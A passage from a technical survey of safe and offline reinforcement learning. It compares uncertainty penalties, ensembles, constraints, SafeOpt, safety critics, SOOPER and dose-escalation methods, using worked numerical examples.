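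*MOReL* (2020) replaces the graded penalty with a cut-off. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and sends every unknown pair to an artificial terminal state called HALT with a reward of $-\kappa$. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the practical test. If $s'_i$ and $s'_j$ are the next states that two networks predict, the pair is unknown when

$$\max_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s'_i - s'_j \rVert > \text{threshold}$$

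Suppose a moderate speed has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while a high speed has a reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 1.5. With $\lambda = 1$, MOPO's formula gives 2.9 and 3.5, so the agent prefers the high speed. If MOReL used the same uncertainties with a threshold of 1 and $\kappa = 100$, it would treat the high speed as a catastrophe. With a threshold of 2, it would apply no penalty. The threshold creates an artificial edge where the networks' predictions begin to differ by more than that amount, and this protects the agent only if the artificial edge comes before the real one.

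The low reward at HALT also matters because ending the run does not always deter the agent by itself. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the imagined run in unfamiliar regions and gives no further reward, which deters an agent that would otherwise keep earning positive rewards. In a task like the cliff walk, where every step gives a reward of −1, an early end would instead attract the agent unless the designer shifted the rewards.

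These methods have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset contains examples of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to penalise epistemic uncertainty and uses it to train real robots from recorded data. Buckman and colleagues show that both MOPO and MOReL fit their theory of uncertainty penalties, but add that there is no good theoretical justification for deriving the penalty from ensembles.

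### Does disagreement rise near danger?

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether ensembles help agents avoid catastrophes in environments with new layouts but the same kind of danger as in training.

Their gridworlds were 5×5, with one goal cell worth +1 and one lava cell worth −1. An episode ended when the agent reached either cell or after fifty steps. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in a harder one it saw only a 3×3 area around itself and uncovered the rest by moving. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and entering the lava counted as a catastrophe.

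After training on 1,000 layouts, an agent using an ordinary deep Q-network still entered the lava in some test layouts. Averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained networks reduced the number of catastrophes. In one layout, an agent using a single network would have moved into the lava, but the average Q-value across all nine was highest for a safe move. The agent used only the average and did not lower its estimates when the networks disagreed, so the improvement came from cancelling individual errors, not from pessimism.

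Kenton and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a blocker, to recognise catastrophic actions. If the blocker rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried the next best, and the episode ended if no action passed. The blocker reduced catastrophes too, but with more than 100 training layouts, the agent using it solved fewer test layouts than the ordinary network did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that it rejected too many safe actions.

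Kenton and colleagues then moved to a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences did not significantly reduce catastrophes, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. They attribute the difference from the gridworld to timing. A fatal move in the gridworld leads straight into the lava, while in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after jumping.

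Finally, they tested whether the ensemble could predict a catastrophe, so that the agent could ask a human for help. Their warning score was

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. They compared the rates of correct and false alarms on 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels and a warning one step ahead, including $\sigma$ improved the predictions. It helped less for warnings ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels.

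Disagreement therefore carried some information about danger, but mostly at the last moment. One step before landing in the lava, the CoinRun agent is already in the air and can no longer avoid it.

### Networks that share a mistake

Upadhyay cites evidence that ensembles disagree more on inputs unlike their training data. Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous, however, and an ensemble can also agree on a false value. Write the estimate of network $j$ as

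$$Q_j = Q + b + e_j$$

where $Q$ is the true value, $b$ is an error that all the networks share, and $e_j$ is the individual error of network $j$. The differences between the networks depend only on the individual errors. The shared error could be enormous without affecting them.

In the straight-line example, if each member of an ensemble fits its line to a random resample of the 100 observations, the spread of the predictions is about 0.020 at 0.9 and 0.027 at 1.1. The penalty would have to be about 29 times the spread to rank the disastrous setting, 1.1, below 0.9, and about 290 times with 10,000 observations. A behaviour constraint avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the lines disagreeing.

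Neural networks trained on the same records also tend to extrapolate trends in the same way, and they may share training targets. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate from $N$ critics and trains all of them toward a target based on that minimum, so an overestimate they all share carries over into the target and then into every critic. Resampling the data doesn't supply missing failures either, since resampling fifty safe passes can only produce more safe passes.

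Searching for a good action makes the problem worse. An agent that maximises the mean of the networks' estimates minus their spread favours actions whose values the networks all overestimate by similar amounts, because the spread is then small.

Upadhyay explains that EDAC, an extension of SAC-N, encourages the critic networks to differ in how their values change with the action. If their slopes differ, their estimates spread apart outside the data, and the penalty grows with distance from it. This can keep the critics from all extrapolating the same way, but the added disagreement comes from the training rule, not from evidence about where the edge lies.

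### Calibrating the penalty

The same amount of disagreement among an ensemble's members can be alarming in one task and trivial in another. Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, tries to put disagreement on a common scale with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses held-out data to set error limits without assuming a particular distribution.

UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. IQL estimates a state's value as an expectile, a weighted average in which values above the estimate get weight $\tau$ and values below it get weight $1-\tau$. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, the estimate is $10\tau$. This equals the ordinary average, 5, at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches the value of the best recorded action, 10, as $\tau$ nears 1.

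IQL uses the same $\tau$ everywhere, whereas UNIQ adjusts it to each state:

1. Hold out 20% of the records and compute how far the current values miss the one-step target on each, $|r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)|$.
2. Find the level $\hat q$ that a chosen share of these errors, such as 90%, does not exceed.
3. Divide the ensemble's spread in each state by this level, which gives $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$.
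4. Use a lower $\tau$ where $u(s)$ is high, and also subtract $k\sigma$ from the value of the next state in the Q-learning target.

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new record from the same source will have an error of at most $\hat q$ with at least the chosen probability. But $\hat q$ measures errors on recorded transitions, while $\sigma$ measures disagreement between networks. Because $\hat q$ is a single number for the whole dataset, dividing $\sigma$ by it also doesn't change which states look more uncertain. Upadhyay describes this division as a global rescaling and not a guarantee for each state. The guarantee also doesn't hold for a policy that goes beyond the recorded speeds, because its data no longer come from the same source.

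UNIQ still needs its penalty weight, $k$, to be set by hand. In a smaller test on four datasets, Upadhyay tried different values of $k$, applying each to every task. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the score fell from 58.1 at $k=0$ to 47.5 at $k=0.5$ and 13.7 at $k=1$. The penalty did the most harm on that dataset, so the final version removes it there by setting $k=0$ and uses $k=0.5$ for the others.

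It is unclear from the same test how much the disagreement helps. The full method averaged 59.4 with three networks per ensemble. A version with one network, whose spread is always zero, averaged 59.1, and a version with five averaged 47.2. These scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

The single-run results also fit poorly with the main results. The full method scored 59.3 on the hopping-robot dataset in the single run, but averaged 101.6 over three runs in the main comparison. If the single run was one of those three, the other two must have averaged about 123, more than any score in the comparison. Shorter training in the single run could explain the gap, since the method improved on this dataset only after about 700,000 steps.

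### Are behaviour constraints obsolete?

Buckman and colleagues predicted in 2020 that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would bring dramatic improvements and make behaviour constraints such as CQL obsolete. Upadhyay's 2026 comparison gives some evidence on this prediction. It covers nine datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, for three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

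| Method | Source of caution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 50.4 |
| TD3+BC | Behaviour constraint | 76.4 |
| CQL | Lowers values of unrecorded actions | 78.3 |
| IQL | Learns values from recorded actions only | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | Lowest of many critics | 83.5 |
| UNIQ | IQL with an adjustable $\tau$ and ensemble penalty | 85.2 |
| ReBRAC | Behaviour constraint with careful tuning | 89.7 |
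| EDAC | Lowest of many critics trained to differ | 92.9 |

An ensemble method has the highest average, consistent with the prediction, but ReBRAC, which uses a behaviour constraint, is only 3.2 points behind. ReBRAC beats SAC-N by 6.2 points, and Upadhyay estimates that ReBRAC needs about half as much memory as EDAC. On one hopping-robot dataset, SAC-N scored 40.8 and ReBRAC scored 102.3. Upadhyay took the other methods' scores from published reports, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gaps.

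Newer methods also still include behaviour constraints. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds its lower bound to TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL, which both keep the policy near the data. The prediction has therefore not come true so far, but it depended on a principled way to estimate uncertainty in neural networks, which ensembles don't provide.

None of these scores measures safety near a catastrophic boundary. In two of the three robot tasks, a fall ends the run, and the robot loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining time. In the third, the run continues after a fall. No outcome carries a very large loss, and the comparison reports average scores without counting falls. An average of 95 could come from a policy that scores 95 every time, or from one that scores 100 in nineteen runs and 0 in the twentieth. Kenton and colleagues did count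 catastrophes, and in CoinRun their ensembles hardly reduced them.

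## Keeping a margin from an edge whose position is unknown

Behaviour constraints and ensembles respond to how unfamiliar an action is, which is only loosely related to how close it is to the edge. An agent can instead treat the edge's position as unknown and work out how far to stay from its best guess of where the edge is.

### The margin that expected value requires

Suppose an agent picks a setting $x$. The payoff is $x$ up to a limit $c$, and −20 beyond it. The agent doesn't know $c$ but believes it is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. If the agent acts on its best guess and chooses $x = 1$, it has a 50% chance of crossing the limit, and the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 20 = −9.5.

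Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the limit lies below $x$, and $f(x)$ the density of the belief at $x$. The expected payoff is

$$U(x) = x\,[1 - F(x)] - 20\,F(x)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the best setting:

$$1 - F(x) = (x + 20)\,f(x)$$

The left side is the gain from raising the setting slightly, which the agent receives only if the limit is higher still. The right side is the probability density of crossing the limit during that step, multiplied by the loss from crossing, $x + 20$. At $x = 0.8$ the left side is 0.98 and the right side is 11.2, so the agent should lower the setting. The two sides balance at about 0.70, three standard deviations below the best guess. At that setting, the chance of crossing is about 0.15% and the expected payoff is 0.67. If the penalty for crossing is 200 instead of 20, the best setting is about 0.63.

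An agent that maximises expected payoff therefore keeps a margin without any pessimism, because going too close to the edge loses much more than staying too far back. Compared with the optimum, choosing 0.5 lowers the expected payoff by 0.17, while choosing 0.9 lowers it by about 3.1.

If the agent's belief about the limit is correct, the chosen setting earns 0.67 on average, as the agent expected, so the optimizer's curse does not affect this margin. The curse appears when the agent also chooses between several edges. Suppose ten routes all have a limit of 1, and the agent has an independent estimate of each limit with a standard error of 0.1. It takes the route with the highest estimate and stays 0.30 below that estimate. On a single route, this margin would fail about 0.13% of the time. On the selected route, it fails about 1.3% of the time, because the highest of ten estimates is too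 high by 0.15 on average.

### When the belief has a heavy tail

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. If the agent's belief has this form, with a scale of 0.1, and the penalty for crossing is 20, the best setting drops from 0.70 to about 0.52.

Part of this change comes from the width of the distribution, since the t distribution with a scale of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.17. A normal belief with that standard deviation also gives about 0.52. The effect of the tail itself appears when the loss is larger:

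| Belief about the limit | Best setting, loss of 20 | Expected payoff | Best setting, loss of 200 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Student t, scale 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.19 |

At the best setting, the density of the limit is roughly one divided by the loss, so a loss ten times larger requires a density ten times smaller. The normal density falls so fast that, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an extra margin of 0.07 is enough. The density of this t distribution falls more slowly, roughly as the inverse fourth power of the distance, so the margin must grow from 0.48 to 0.89. With a loss of 200, no setting has a positive expected payoff, and the agent should stay out if it can do so without penalty.

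An agent rarely has enough data to tell which tail is right. Suppose it has a record of 20 earlier limits and its estimates of them. Under the t distribution, a limit falls more than 0.3 below its estimate 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.13% under the normal distribution. Even if the t distribution is correct, the record has a 56% chance of containing no such error.

An agent that considers both beliefs plausible can protect itself through pessimism, judging each setting by the lower of its two expected payoffs. With a loss of 20, it chooses 0.52. If the narrow normal belief was right, this choice lowers its expected payoff by about 0.15. If the t distribution was right, its expected payoff is 0.34, compared with 0.10 at a setting of 0.70. With a loss of 200, the protection matters much more, because the setting of 0.63 that suits the normal belief would average −2.9 under the t distribution.

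### Limiting the chance of catastrophe

All of these calculations require a number for the loss. A designer who can't say whether a death counts as −1,000 or −1,000,000 may find it easier to state how much risk is acceptable. The agent then estimates the reward and the chance of catastrophe separately, and picks the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated chance of catastrophe is below that limit. With the normal belief, a limit of 1% permits settings up to 0.77, and 0.1% permits settings up to 0.69.

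Because the agent can only estimate the chance of catastrophe, a pessimistic agent compares an upper bound on that chance with the limit. For the speed with fifty recorded passes and no crash, the 95% upper bound was 5.8%. A 1% limit would rule out that speed until the log held about 300 passes without a crash.

The limit can also apply to an expected cost instead of a probability. Reinforcement learning calls a problem of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

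$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where $c$ is a cost that the designer defines separately from the reward, and $d$ is the safety budget. If the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode, and the sum is undiscounted, the left side is the probability of failure.

### Raising a dose without overshooting

Cancer researchers face an unknown edge in phase I trials, which give a new drug to patients for the first time. Higher doses are usually more effective and more toxic. Researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share $\theta$ of patients suffer a severe side effect, called a dose-limiting toxicity. They set $\theta$ fairly high, for example at one third, if the side effects are reversible, and low if they are life-threatening.

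Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, introduced escalation with overdose control, which limits the chance that any given dose is too high. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a model in which the chance of toxicity rises smoothly with the dose, and a prior for the maximum tolerated dose $\gamma$.
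2. Give the first patient a dose that clinicians believe to be safe. If that patient has a severe reaction, stop the trial.
3. After each result, update the distribution of $\gamma$.
4. Give the next patient the dose that exceeds $\gamma$ with probability $\alpha$, according to the updated distribution.

The constant $\alpha$ is the feasibility bound, which was 0.25 in the original design. This value means that, under the model, the chance of exceeding the tolerated dose is one in four, not that a quarter of patients will have a severe reaction.

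The rule is equivalent to minimising an expected loss in which each unit of overdose adds $1-\alpha$ to the loss and each unit of underdose adds $\alpha$. If $\Pi(x)$ is the probability that $\gamma$ is below $x$, raising the dose slightly adds $(1-\alpha)\,\Pi(x)$ per unit to the expected loss and removes $\alpha\,[1-\Pi(x)]$. These are equal when $\Pi(x) = \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, an overdose is three times worse than an underdose of the same size. Reproducing the 0.15% chance of crossing in the example with a loss of 20 would require $\alpha = 0.0015$, which makes an overdose about 670 times worse. Overdose control as trials use it therefore suits an edge where harm increases gradually, and a cliff needs a much smaller $\alpha$.

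Even at the usual values of $\alpha$, the first step can be large. In a trial of the drug R115777, the prior was uniform over the possible doses, 60 to 600 mg/m², and $\alpha$ began at 0.3. If the first patient tolerates 60, the rule gives 222 for the second. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) points out that clinicians may consider such a jump too large. Many trials therefore start with a low $\alpha$ and raise it to 0.5 as evidence accumulates. In the R115777 trial, $\alpha$ had reached 0.5 after 33 patients, and the rule gave 328 for the next. The 95% interval for the tolerated dose still ran from about 160 to 536.

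Raising $\alpha$ on a fixed schedule creates a new problem, because the recommended dose can then go up just after a patient has had a severe reaction. Wheeler and colleagues avoid this by raising $\alpha$ only after patients who had none:

$$\alpha_{n+1} = \min\left\{0.5,\ \alpha_{\min} + (0.5 - \alpha_{\min})\,\frac{m_n}{S}\right\}$$

Here $m_n$ is the number of patients without a severe reaction after the first patient, and $S$ controls how quickly $\alpha$ rises. For a trial with 40 patients and $\theta = 1/3$, $S$ is $12\tfrac{2}{3}$, so $\alpha$ rises from 0.25 by about two percentage points for each patient without a severe reaction. In simulated trials, this version identified the tolerated dose better than a fixed $\alpha$ in most scenarios.

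Tighiouart and Rogatko stress that the protection depends on how accurate the distribution of $\gamma$ is. Their example is a trial of the drug ABR-217620 with a target toxicity rate of 20%. The model adjusted the dose for an antibody in the patient's blood but not for the type of cancer. Of all 39 patients, 15.4% had a severe reaction, which is below the target. But the rate was 36.4% among the 11 patients with kidney cancer and about 7% among the other 28. They conclude that the doses were too high for the kidney cancer patients and too low for the others. With so few patients, however, the difference could be due to chance. If the true rate in the kidney group had been 20%, four or more reactions among 11 patients would still occur about 16% of the time, and the 95% interval for the effect of cancer type included zero.

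Many drugs come only in fixed doses, so the trial must round the recommended dose. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes rounding down as safer and rounding to the nearest dose as better for exploring the available doses. Rounding to the nearest dose can raise the chance of an overdose above $\alpha$.

### Growing a certified safe set

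Overdose control assumes a particular toxicity curve. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes a weaker assumption about how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next. As *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains, the algorithm starts from a set of settings already known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the reward and to each safety measure. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting.

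Suppose a setting is safe if a measured quantity $g$, such as the grip a tyre has in reserve, is at least zero. Let $l_n(x)$ be a lower confidence bound on $g(x)$ after $n$ tests, and suppose that $g$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of $x$. The new safe set contains every setting $x'$ for which some setting $x$ in the old safe set satisfies

$$l_n(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0$$

For example, suppose the true reserve is $1 - x$, so the edge is at 1, and each test gives a lower bound 0.04 below the truth. The designer doesn't know the slope and assumes a cautious $L = 2$. A test at 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.46, which certifies settings up to 0.5 + 0.46/2 = 0.73. A test at 0.73 extends the certified set to about 0.85, and the next extends it to 0.90. The steps keep shrinking, and the set never grows past 0.96, which leaves a margin of 0.04 due to the measurement error.

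SafeOpt uses pessimistic estimates to determine which settings are safe to test, then optimistic ones to choose which of those are worth testing. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes two groups of candidates. Potential maximizers are safe settings whose upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe setting. Expanders are safe settings that would allow at least one new setting to be certified as safe if their measured safety equaled its upper bound. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest confidence interval. At the end, it recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on the reward.

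*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety measures and proves that if the safe set can grow at the required accuracy, it must do so after a finite number of tests. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified version to small flying robots. It drops $L$ and counts a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound on performance is above a threshold. The most uncertain candidates usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the algorithm spends many of its tests there.

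SafeOpt depends on a safety measure that declines before the catastrophe. If the reserve of grip stayed at 0.5 up to a setting of 0.9 and then fell to zero at 1.0, SafeOpt would use a test at 0.85 to certify settings up to 1.08. The assumed $L$ of 2 would be too low, because the true slope near the edge would be 5. Using the reward as the safety measure is worse, because the reward drops suddenly and no finite $L$ is valid for a sudden drop. In the straight-line example, a designer who takes $L = 1$ from the samples and counts any positive reward as safe would use the sample at 0.9 to certify settings up to 1.8, past the disastrous setting of 1.1.

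The set also grows only through neighbouring settings, so SafeOpt may never reach a better safe region on the far side of a dangerous one. For sequential tasks, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds the requirement that the agent can reach a state safely and return from it to the safe set. The CoinRun agent in mid-air above the lava would fail this test. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the requirement to environments where actions have random results, but still starts from a given safe set.

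### Learning where failure is likely

SafeOpt works best when there are only a few settings to adjust. For larger problems, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network called the safety critic. Its output $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, not a safe starting set.

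The critic should overestimate this probability, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the extra term in conservative Q-learning. They train it to minimise

$$w\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q_C(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q_C(s,a)\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q_C(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the agent's store of past experience, $\pi$ its current policy, $y$ the usual target and $w$ the strength of the correction. In a table of values, this would raise the estimate for each action by $w\,(\pi/\pi_D - 1)$, where $\pi_D$ is the action's share of the records in that state. An action that the policy has only recently come to prefer therefore looks more dangerous than its record suggests.

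The agent then screens its own actions. It draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated failure probability, provided that this is below a threshold $\epsilon$. If no action passes, the agent takes the least dangerous one anyway. The threshold depends on recent experience:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, a failure rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.0002. If the failure rate rises above 3%, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can fall below it, so the agent always takes the least dangerous action it has sampled.

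Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a limit on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability, it is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimation. The constant $\delta$ limits how much one update can change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect the update has on the failure probability in any state. The part that contains $\epsilon_C$ can easily dominate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a very small $\delta$ of 0.0001, it adds about 140 times $\epsilon_C$ to the limit, so the limit says little unless updates hardly affect safety or the critic overestimates a lot.

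They tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that walks without falling. It cut the rate of failures by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned about as much reward or more. A comparison method that used an ensemble instead of the conservative correction also approached zero failures, but later in training. Another subtracted a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure and failed more often than the agent with the safety critic. This doesn't show that constraints are better than penalties in general, because they tested only one size of penalty and the agent with the safety critic also screened its actions.

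Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set $\chi$ to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The average number of failures dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. Until the agent has failed, every record is labelled "no failure", so the critic has no data on where failures happen. The method therefore only suits systems that can tolerate some failures, such as a robot that can fall a few dozen times.

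### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent can avoid having to learn from early failures by starting with a policy that is already safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) calls this a prior policy and builds an algorithm named SOOPER around it. The prior policy may be slow and clumsy. Designers can train it in a simulator or from recorded data, cautiously enough to allow for differences from the real system.

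SOOPER learns an ensemble of models of the environment and uses it to estimate the cost of an action in a particular way. The estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ assumes that the agent takes action $a$ now and that the prior policy controls every step afterwards:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the prior policy, $\sigma$ measures the disagreement between the models, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of pessimism. Before each action, the agent adds this estimate to the discounted cost $c_{<t}$ it has already run up, and checks whether

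$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The agent takes an action if the cost used so far, the predicted cost and an allowance for uncertainty together fit within the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has used 1.5. A faster driving line has a predicted cost of 2, plus 1 for uncertainty, both already discounted. The total is 4.5, so the agent may try it. If the uncertainty added 2 instead, the total would be 5.5 and the prior policy would take over. The agent can thus try actions the prior policy would never choose, as long as the prior policy can still recover from them within the budget.

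The agent practises in its learned model, where each run ends when the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there, whereas MOReL, which also ends imagined runs early, uses a fixed penalty that the designer has to choose. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the models disagree. Data from these states reduce the uncertainty, which lowers $Q_c$ and lets the agent act for longer before the prior policy takes over.

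Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget and performance approaches the best the budget allows. They assume that the true environment lies within the models' error limits and that the prior policy is safe in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. Their implementation uses ensembles, whose members can all make the same wrong prediction.

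SOOPER was tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times a second, and the prior policy came from a simulator. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at impact, so a gentle touch counted for little. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within its limit on average cost throughout training. In a second experiment, the prior policy was trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the limit.

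In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, even though each prior policy had been trained with different physics. None of the three algorithms in the main comparison did. Wendl and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole while staying within a marked range. Larger values kept the cost within the limit more reliably and reduced the reward only slightly. This result is direct evidence that pessimism about cost improves safety during learning, but it comes from a single task.

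The budget applies to the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed it. Wendl and colleagues leave it to future work to limit the probability of entering particular states. For an irreversible disaster, that probability matters more than an average cost over many runs.

### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for danger, such as Lipton and colleagues' fear penalty. Suppose the payoff in the first example rises from $x$ to $100x$ while the penalty for crossing the limit stays at 20. With the normal belief, the best setting moves from 0.70 to about 0.83, and the chance of crossing rises from 0.15% to about 4.4%. This is the right decision if 20 accurately measures the harm of a crossing. But if 20 was a rough stand-in for an injury, the larger reward leads the agent to take a risk that the designer never meant to allow. An agent required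 to keep the chance of crossing at or below 0.15% would stay at 0.70 however large the reward became.

A constraint has the opposite weakness, because the agent gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires. With a limit of 1%, it chooses 0.77 whether the loss from a crossing is 20 or 200. When the loss is 200, its expected payoff is −1.2, while a setting of 0.63 would have given 0.61. A designer who knows roughly how large the loss is can combine a penalty for the ordinary trade-off with a limit that no reward can override.

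During training, a limit can act like a penalty. Bharadhwaj and colleagues enforce their limit partly by multiplying the estimated failure probability by an adjustable factor and subtracting the result from the objective. They adjust this factor as training proceeds, and a policy can break the limit until the factor has risen far enough. Their screening of individual actions doesn't depend on the factor.

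A constraint can also leave the agent with no permitted action. With the heavy-tailed belief and a limit of 0.1%, even a setting of zero is too risky, since the chance that the limit lies below zero is 0.106%. An agent with a penalty always has a highest-scoring option, even if every option is terrible. Methods with constraints need a rule for this case:

| Method | What the designer must supply | If nothing new passes the test |
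|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The size of the loss | The agent takes the highest-scoring option |
| Overdose control | A first dose believed to be safe, and a toxicity model | The trial stops |
| SafeOpt | Settings known to be safe, and a limit on how fast safety changes | The agent stays within the current safe set |
| Safety critic | A signal for failure, and tolerance for early failures | The agent takes the least dangerous action it has drawn |
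| SOOPER | A safe prior policy, and well-calibrated models | The prior policy takes over |

*Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* describes an optional rule for overdose control that ends the trial if even the lowest dose is too likely to be toxic. The safety critic's rule of choosing the least dangerous action is the riskiest of these, because that action may still be very dangerous.

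Overdose control, SafeOpt and SOOPER all need a known safe start, and their guarantees don't apply if that start is unsafe. A driver can begin at walking pace, and doctors can begin with a dose that earlier evidence supports. Stopping is also a safe fallback for a trial, and usually for a car. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designer would need a prior policy that can land it.

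## Guarding against dangers the agent has never seen

SafeOpt needs a quantity that declines before the agent reaches the boundary, a safety critic needs recorded failures, and an uncertainty penalty needs a measure of uncertainty that rises where there is danger. None of these methods protects against a danger that has never occurred and that nobody thought to measure. Suppose a delivery robot has always driven around a lake. The lake freezes, and the route across the ice is much shorter. The robot has no record of a vehicle breaking through, and its designer never considered ice.

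Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent to guard against dangers it has never seen. It plans for the worst of many plausible accounts of the world, so the designer doesn't have to list the dangers. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe.

### Choosing for the worst plausible world

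A world-model is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent starts with a prior weight for each model in a large set. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. A model can use the whole history, so the agent never needs to see the same state twice.

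Suppose the robot has four world-models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do values, because the robot multiplies each expected return by $1-\gamma$.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ice holds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B: the ice holds, but all surfaces are slippery | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| C: the ice holds, but snow slows the robot everywhere | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
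| D: the same as A, but the ice breaks | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0 |

The agent finds its policy in four steps:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior weight.
2. Keep the top ones until their weights add up to more than a chosen number $\beta$.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of the models kept.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the agent follows

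$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

A robot that averaged over all four models would value the ice at 0.82 and the road at 0.58, so it would cross the ice. A pessimistic robot with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps models A, B and C. Its worst-case values are 0.70 for the ice and 0.50 for the road, so it also crosses. With $\beta = 0.98$, it keeps model D as well, which lowers the worst case for the ice to 0, so it stays on the road.

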